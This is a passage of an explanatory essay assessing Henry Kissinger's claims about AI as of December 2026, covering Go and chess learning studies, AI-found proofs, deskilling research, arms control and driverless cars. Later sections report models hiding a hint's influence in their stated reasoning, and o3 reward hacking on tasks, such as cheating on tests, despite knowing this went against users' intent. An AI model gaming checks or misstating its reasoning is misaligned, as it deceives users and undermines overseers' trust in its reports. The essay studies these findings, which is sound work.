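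The new statement is right about the programs that had prompted his interest. DeepMind's engineers decided how AlphaZero would score a finished game of chess: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the numbers inside its network so that it became better at predicting and achieving a high score, but it could not change the scoring, so training could not have made AlphaZero aim for draws or beautiful games over wins. Without being told to, AlphaZero did pick up habits that look like aims, such as giving up a piece to restrict the enemy king, but it kept them because they helped it win. The same is true of AlphaGo. The 2018 wording makes most sense if Kissinger mistook such intermediate aims for ends.

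Most of his argument holds without the claim. The chatbot Tay went wrong without having any goals of its own. A system can pursue exactly the goal its designers gave it and still be unable to explain its choices, and people can lose a skill by relying on a machine as simple as a pocket calculator. But without the claim, he can't draw a sharp line between automation and AI. The difference is one of degree, and depends on how much of the method for reaching a goal the designers leave to the machine.

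Kissinger put this better in 2021, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that a computer might pursue people's objectives by very slightly different means, and that after five years the result could be far from what they had intended. He gave TIME the military example of a weapon that is assigned one target but selects another that it rates as a better match for the criteria.

At the same Council event, Schmidt repeated the 2018 claim as a forecast. He expected that in about fifteen years computers would begin setting their own objective function, the score a system tries to maximise.

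### Is AI "unstoppable"?

"The Metamorphosis" calls the AI revolution "unstoppable" in its second paragraph and adds only that trying to halt it would hand the future to more courageous people. Kissinger gave a fuller argument in October 2023, the month before he died, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an article with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Kissinger and Allison (2023) wrote that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. They expected Elon Musk's proposed six-month pause to fail, as the 1946 plan for international control of atomic weapons had, because leading states would have to give up some of their sovereignty. Commercial competition also works against a pause.

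The historical claim is too strong, because President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and Kissinger signed the directive that put the decision into effect. But this example also supports his argument, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Kissinger and Allison's own article also described successful limits on technology, including a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and a treaty restricting missile defences.

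Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the premise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, his review of Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's later book for Issues in Science and Technology, he quotes a version of the line about courage and remarks that most readers will naturally choose "Team Courage". He thought the three were using a claim of inevitability to assume an outcome that people could contest. Governments were contesting it, he wrote, by adopting international principles for AI, and the UN's human rights chief had called for a ban on AI techniques that violate human rights law.

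Calling AI "unstoppable" can mean that nobody can make it disappear, which is hard to dispute because researchers in many countries know how to build it. It can also mean that people have no say over how fast AI advances, what it is for or how it works, but that does not follow from the first claim. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher can hardly have believed the second claim, or they would have had no reason to discuss audits and human checks.

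### The Age of AI

The three expanded their ideas into a book, *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, published in November 2021. Its newer examples included halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found by using AI to search a vast number of compounds, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. In *Our AI Odyssey*, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) praised the book's lucidity and wisdom. When he tried GPT-3 himself, it wrote a plausible false news story about him in less than a minute.

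Nye agreed that AI arms control would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms. He thought governments might still restrict particular uses, such as weapons that choose their own targets, and keep automatic decisions away from nuclear systems. Such restrictions are more practical than limits on AI in general, but compliance would still be hard to check. His main complaint was that the authors offered too few solutions. They did end by proposing a national commission of leading figures from government, business and academia to keep the country competitive in AI and draw attention to the technology's cultural implications. Kissinger had asked for a commission before, but the added aim of competitiveness sounds more like Schmidt's.

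Other reviewers were harsher. In *The Age of AI* (2023), a review for a US military journal, John Sutherlin found the book nebulous and poorly researched. Rotenberg thought that Kissinger's 2018 warning about faster and bigger mistakes was missing from the book. A writer for The Nation replied that this was "not entirely accurate", since some of Kissinger's gloom remained.

When he spoke for himself, Kissinger still made the deskilling argument of 2018, without any claim about machines' goals. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that much human achievement had come from people who struggled with a problem for years and considered even improbable alternatives. His "deepest concern" was that AI would make knowledge so easy to get that people would leave the final thinking to it. He wanted the human mind to stay self-reliant enough to be AI's equal partner, but admitted that he didn't know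 how to achieve this.

### Arms control

In February 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher responded to ChatGPT. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, quotes their view that such systems could transform human thought more than anything since the invention of printing. Kissinger's article with Allison that October was much more about governments. It took up how to apply arms control to something nobody can count, the problem "The Metamorphosis" had left unsolved.

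Kissinger and Allison listed three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, its main advances are ideas and software rather than objects that inspectors can count, and it moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. They recommended starting talks early. The United States and the Soviet Union had found it useful to tell each other how they kept their weapons away from terrorists and rogue officers, and neither had to reveal a war plan. Kissinger and Allison proposed private talks between President Biden and President Xi about AI's risks, an advisory group of scientists from both countries, and eventually an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. This avoids part of the 2019 problem, since governments can compare safety practices without disclosing their best weapons, but it doesn't show how they would verify a limit on those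 weapons.

Kissinger and Allison also called for a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, such as testing new models for extreme risks before release. They wanted former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies to sit on it, and they offered the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, as a model. Five years earlier, Kissinger had asked for "eminent thinkers" instead.

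He and Allison also returned to the possibility of machines setting their own objectives. They wrote that some experts expected this within five years, and they wanted restraints in place before it happened.

The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* objected that the United States was asking China to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while using export controls to keep advanced technology from China itself. The first difference on Kissinger and Allison's list is also a problem for a plan that begins with two presidents. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

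### *Genesis* and the Harvard forum

Kissinger's last book, *Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, appeared in November 2024, a year after his death. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, finished it. Schmidt said on the SCSP podcast that the first book had come out just before ChatGPT and needed updating.

*Genesis* repeats a good deal of the 2018 essay. In the essay, Kissinger wondered whether humanity might share the fate of the Incas when they met the Spanish. According to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the new book compares human readiness for AI with the Aztecs' readiness for the conquistadors. Publishers Weekly's review, also titled *Genesis*, quotes a warning that opaque AI might bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". This is a more precise form of the idea behind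 the title "How the Enlightenment Ends", that people would again believe things because of who, or what, had said them.

*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article from the time of the book's release, extended the deterrence argument. It predicted that countries would keep some stability as long as humans remained the main actors and used AI for advice. If AI became practically independent in politics, diplomacy and war, the balance of power would give way to an "uncharted disequilibrium". The LessWrong reviewer found the book frustratingly vague about such dangers, but thought Kissinger's name might make political and military leaders take them more seriously. Library Journal's review, *Genesis*, faulted the book for treating AI as unstoppable without a persuasive argument, much as Rotenberg had faulted the previous book.

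Schmidt thought some AI development could be stopped. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) reports that he told a Harvard audience, at an event with Allison that month, that there was a boundary past which people would not know what AI systems were doing, "and we should stop". He also told the SCSP audience that it was crucial for the United States to beat China to human-level AI. If the United States is determined to win that race, it will find it hard to be the first to stop.

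Schmidt and Allison returned to Harvard on 1 December 2025 for a forum called "Kissinger and the Future of AI". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), Schmidt said that people still had to tell AI systems to learn, but he expected the systems to be learning and improving on their own within four years. He said that at some point somebody would have to say the technology had gone too far, and that nobody had agreed where that point was. He also said that Kissinger had foreseen the question of what it means to be human in the age of AI when they began working on it 20 years earlier. That date is too early, since Kissinger traced his interest in AI to the Bilderberg talk about ten years before the forum.

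Neither speaker claimed to have settled the question. According to *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, a fuller account of the evening, they put it to the students. They also asked, among other things, how societies should regulate technology that shapes information and influences children's development, and when governments must step in to prevent an AI arms race. Schmidt told the students that preserving human agency and freedom would be "a central challenge for all of you".

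## How the claims have fared by December 2026

Kissinger phrased many of his claims as questions, and researchers have since answered some of them. The best data come from Go, the game that first drew his attention to AI.

### Learning from the machines

In 2018 Kissinger asked whether AlphaGo's unprecedented moves were "beyond the capacity of the human brain", or whether people could learn them now that a machine had demonstrated them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for an answer in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two meant a better move. By this measure, professional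 play hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after 2016 and 2017.

Shin and colleagues also recorded the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their database. That move should come later as the database grows, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier. The new moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored about 0.6 points worse than familiar moves on a 100-point scale, and afterwards about 0.1 points worse.

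Memorising the machine's moves probably explains part of the players' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. Pure memorisation would have supported Kissinger's fear of people "merely accepting the results", and Shin and colleagues tested for it in several ways. When they set aside the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest showed a similar improvement. Play also improved after move 20, by which time almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. And it improved in replies to an opponent who had just left the machine's preferred line, where a memorised sequence is no help.

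A before-and-after comparison has no control group, and Shin and colleagues left open whether novelty caused the better play. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides a comparison group. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new open-source programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades, but no significant effect on the very best players from the neural-network programs that followed AlphaZero. Chess professionals may have had less left to learn because they had already trained for years with programs that could beat them. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style, but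 his style could have changed without his moves becoming measurably better.

Kissinger also wrote that AI had changed Go's nature. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in the opening moves. This is compatible with the novelty found by Shin and colleagues, who followed games as far as move 60. However, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as an AI program. Players can therefore be more original than their predecessors while choosing more of the same moves as AI. None of these studies measured whether players still look to Go for lessons about life, which was the part of the game Kissinger thought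 AI had damaged.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In Go, players worked out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the program's knowledge directly and teach it. For a given position, they compared the numbers inside AlphaZero's network along the sequence of moves it chose with those along sequences it considered but rejected. They then looked for the simplest pattern that separated the two, which they called a concept.

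The researchers kept only the concepts that were useful for teaching, meaning those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining ones because these fitted human games too well to count as new.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. The grandmaster with the lowest initial score improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while the one with the highest improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on three and fell on two.

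In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural developing square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move had weakened the black king just enough that White could give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Human players know each of these ideas but rarely combine them like this.

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which is fair because they had only four participants and no comparison group, and they counted an answer as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would have played. Part of what the grandmasters learned may have been to expect strange moves. Still, the study is good evidence that people can learn at least some of what the machine knows. It also supports Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's 2019 remark in The Atlantic that AI systems "struggle to teach". Researchers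 had to extract the concepts from AlphaZero, and they could teach them only through examples because they found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying.

### Can AI explain its results?

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can give reasons in words. The strongest example of this is in mathematics, where a proof is supposed to contain the whole justification for its result.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude had helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the problem had been open since 1939. The disproof is one explicit map in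 three dimensions, so anyone who knows the algebra can work out its determinant and confirm that no inverse exists. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) does this with a proof-checking program. The counterexample clearly shows that the conjecture is false, but it gives less insight into why, or into how anyone could have thought of it.

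The invariant subspace problem further illustrates what an explanation can be. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space keeps some line in place, which mathematicians use to break complicated transformations into simpler pieces. The question was whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-defined lengths and angles. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a short paper in which Claude proved that it does not, by constructing a transformation that preserves no closed subspace except the zero point and the whole space.

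Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate checkers accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement described the right problem, which mattered because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces in the 1980s. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, making it false, the proof failed, as it should. The mathematician Cătălin Badea then published a step-by-step account of the construction for human readers. In this case, the answer to Kissinger's question is fairly encouraging, because the machine found something new and people can follow why it is true.

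The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much closer to what Kissinger feared. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge had released millions of lines of Lean code but no formal paper. His work with Claude came to more than 250,000 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and he said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that assessing the proof would take time and that he expected the path to real understanding to be "long and difficult".

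Mathematicians can inspect every step of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they cannot yet explain in their own terms why the argument works. The proof is therefore opaque in Kissinger's sense, though this may be temporary. Length alone does not make a proof opaque. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also from 2026, takes about 13 million lines of code, but it follows an argument that specialists have understood since the 1990s.

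Outside mathematics, people often have to rely on the model's own account of its reasons, and the evidence there is less encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

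Both studies used models that are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current. The questions were also easy enough that the models could answer without writing down what mattered, and a model may be less able to leave things out when a task requires it to write out its reasoning. But the studies show that a fluent explanation can misstate how a model reached its answer. Kissinger imagined a car that would admit "I don't know". The models in these experiments instead gave plausible human reasons that weren't the real ones, a possibility he hadn't considered.

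This matters much less for a proof. If Claude gave a false account of how it found the invariant subspace counterexample, the counterexample would still stand, because a checker examines only the proof. A patient who wants to know why a system recommended surgery has no such checker.

### Does reliance on AI weaken human competence?

Kissinger called the loss of human competence his "most ominous concern". Professional Go seems to be a counterexample, but its players study with AI and then have to play without it, whereas many other people use AI while they do the work itself.

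Budzyń and colleagues examined such a case in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

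A drop of six percentage points is large, and these were experienced doctors who had trained without AI, so the result is a serious warning sign. But it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose. The study was observational, the patients before and after were different people, and there was no comparison group of clinics that went without AI over the same months. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose to 1,382 in the later period, so doctors may have done worse because they were tired or hurried. The study also does not show whether the skill would come back with practice.

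Experiments give firmer evidence about learners. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as that group.

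Shen and Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. On a quiz afterwards, developers who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write the code.

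Random assignment makes it much more likely that the chatbot caused the difference in both experiments. But the experiments were short, and they measured failure to acquire new skills rather than loss of existing ones. They also cannot show what years of use would do to a profession. They do suggest that the outcome depends on whether the person or the chatbot does the hard part of the task. This fits Kissinger's argument that people keep the ability to think by thinking. The practical lesson is more hopeful than the one he drew, because designers can build tools that leave the hard part to the learner.

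### Does AI misread its instructions?

Kissinger expected AI to go wrong because it lacked the context to understand what people meant. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, still produce results that nobody asked for, for example by cheating on the task.

Kissinger described an AI that misunderstands its instructions because it lacks context, which is a different failure from cheating. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests. An agent that misunderstands what the program is for might fix the wrong fault. One that cheats might rewrite the tests so that they always pass, even though it may know what the programmer wanted. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that after OpenAI's o3 model had cheated, it asked the model whether its behaviour matched the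 user's intentions. The model answered no ten times out of ten.

The usual explanation is that training rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to get a high score in ways its designers never wanted. More context would not fix this. Kissinger was right to expect unintended results from systems that hadn't turned against their makers, but his explanation, that AI lacks context, fits the chatbot Tay better than it fits a model like o3.

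### Driverless cars

The essay's plainest forecast was that driverless cars would probably be "prevalent on roads within a decade". The decade ends in mid-2028, so the forecast could still come true, but that looks unlikely. In November 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 2,500 driverless taxis in a few cities. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so even ten times as many driverless taxis would be fewer than one vehicle in 10,000.

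A resident of central San Francisco might reasonably call self-driving cars prevalent already. Kissinger did not say how many would count as prevalent, and in 2018 many people in the industry were at least as optimistic as he was. He was right that the cars would have to judge situations no programmer had listed in advance. He seems to have underestimated how long companies would take to make those judgments reliable and then expand from one city to the next.

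### Digital companions

In 2019 Kissinger and his co-authors thought digital companions might become many people's main source of conversation and knowledge "from early childhood onward". Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and that 80% of those users spent more time with real friends than with companions.

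AI companions have clearly spread far beyond the lonely old people and smart speakers of the 2019 essay. But most of the teenagers surveyed didn't rely on a companion more than on friends and family. The survey can't show what will happen to children who grow up with companions from the start, since all its respondents were at least 10 when ChatGPT came out.

Heavy chatbot use tends to go along with loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT over four weeks, and those who spent more time with it each day reported more loneliness. The participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation doesn't show whether the chatbot made them lonelier or lonely people turned to it more.

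### Verdicts on his foresight

Kissinger's admirers have mostly praised him for choosing the subject early. Fortune (2023) noted that AI had preoccupied him years before chatbots became widely known, and quoted him saying he was trying to do for AI what he had done for nuclear weapons, "to call attention to the importance of the impact of this evolution". Global Security Review's *Kissinger Was Right* recommends his approach to statecraft to technologists and policymakers, who often struggle to understand each other. It endorses his diplomacy more than his forecasts, and someone could agree with it while thinking he was wrong about how AI works.

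How early Kissinger was also depends on whom he is compared with. Few former statesmen were writing about opaque AI systems in 2018, but the technology writer Cory Doctorow complained in May of that year that the essay's ideas were years out of date.
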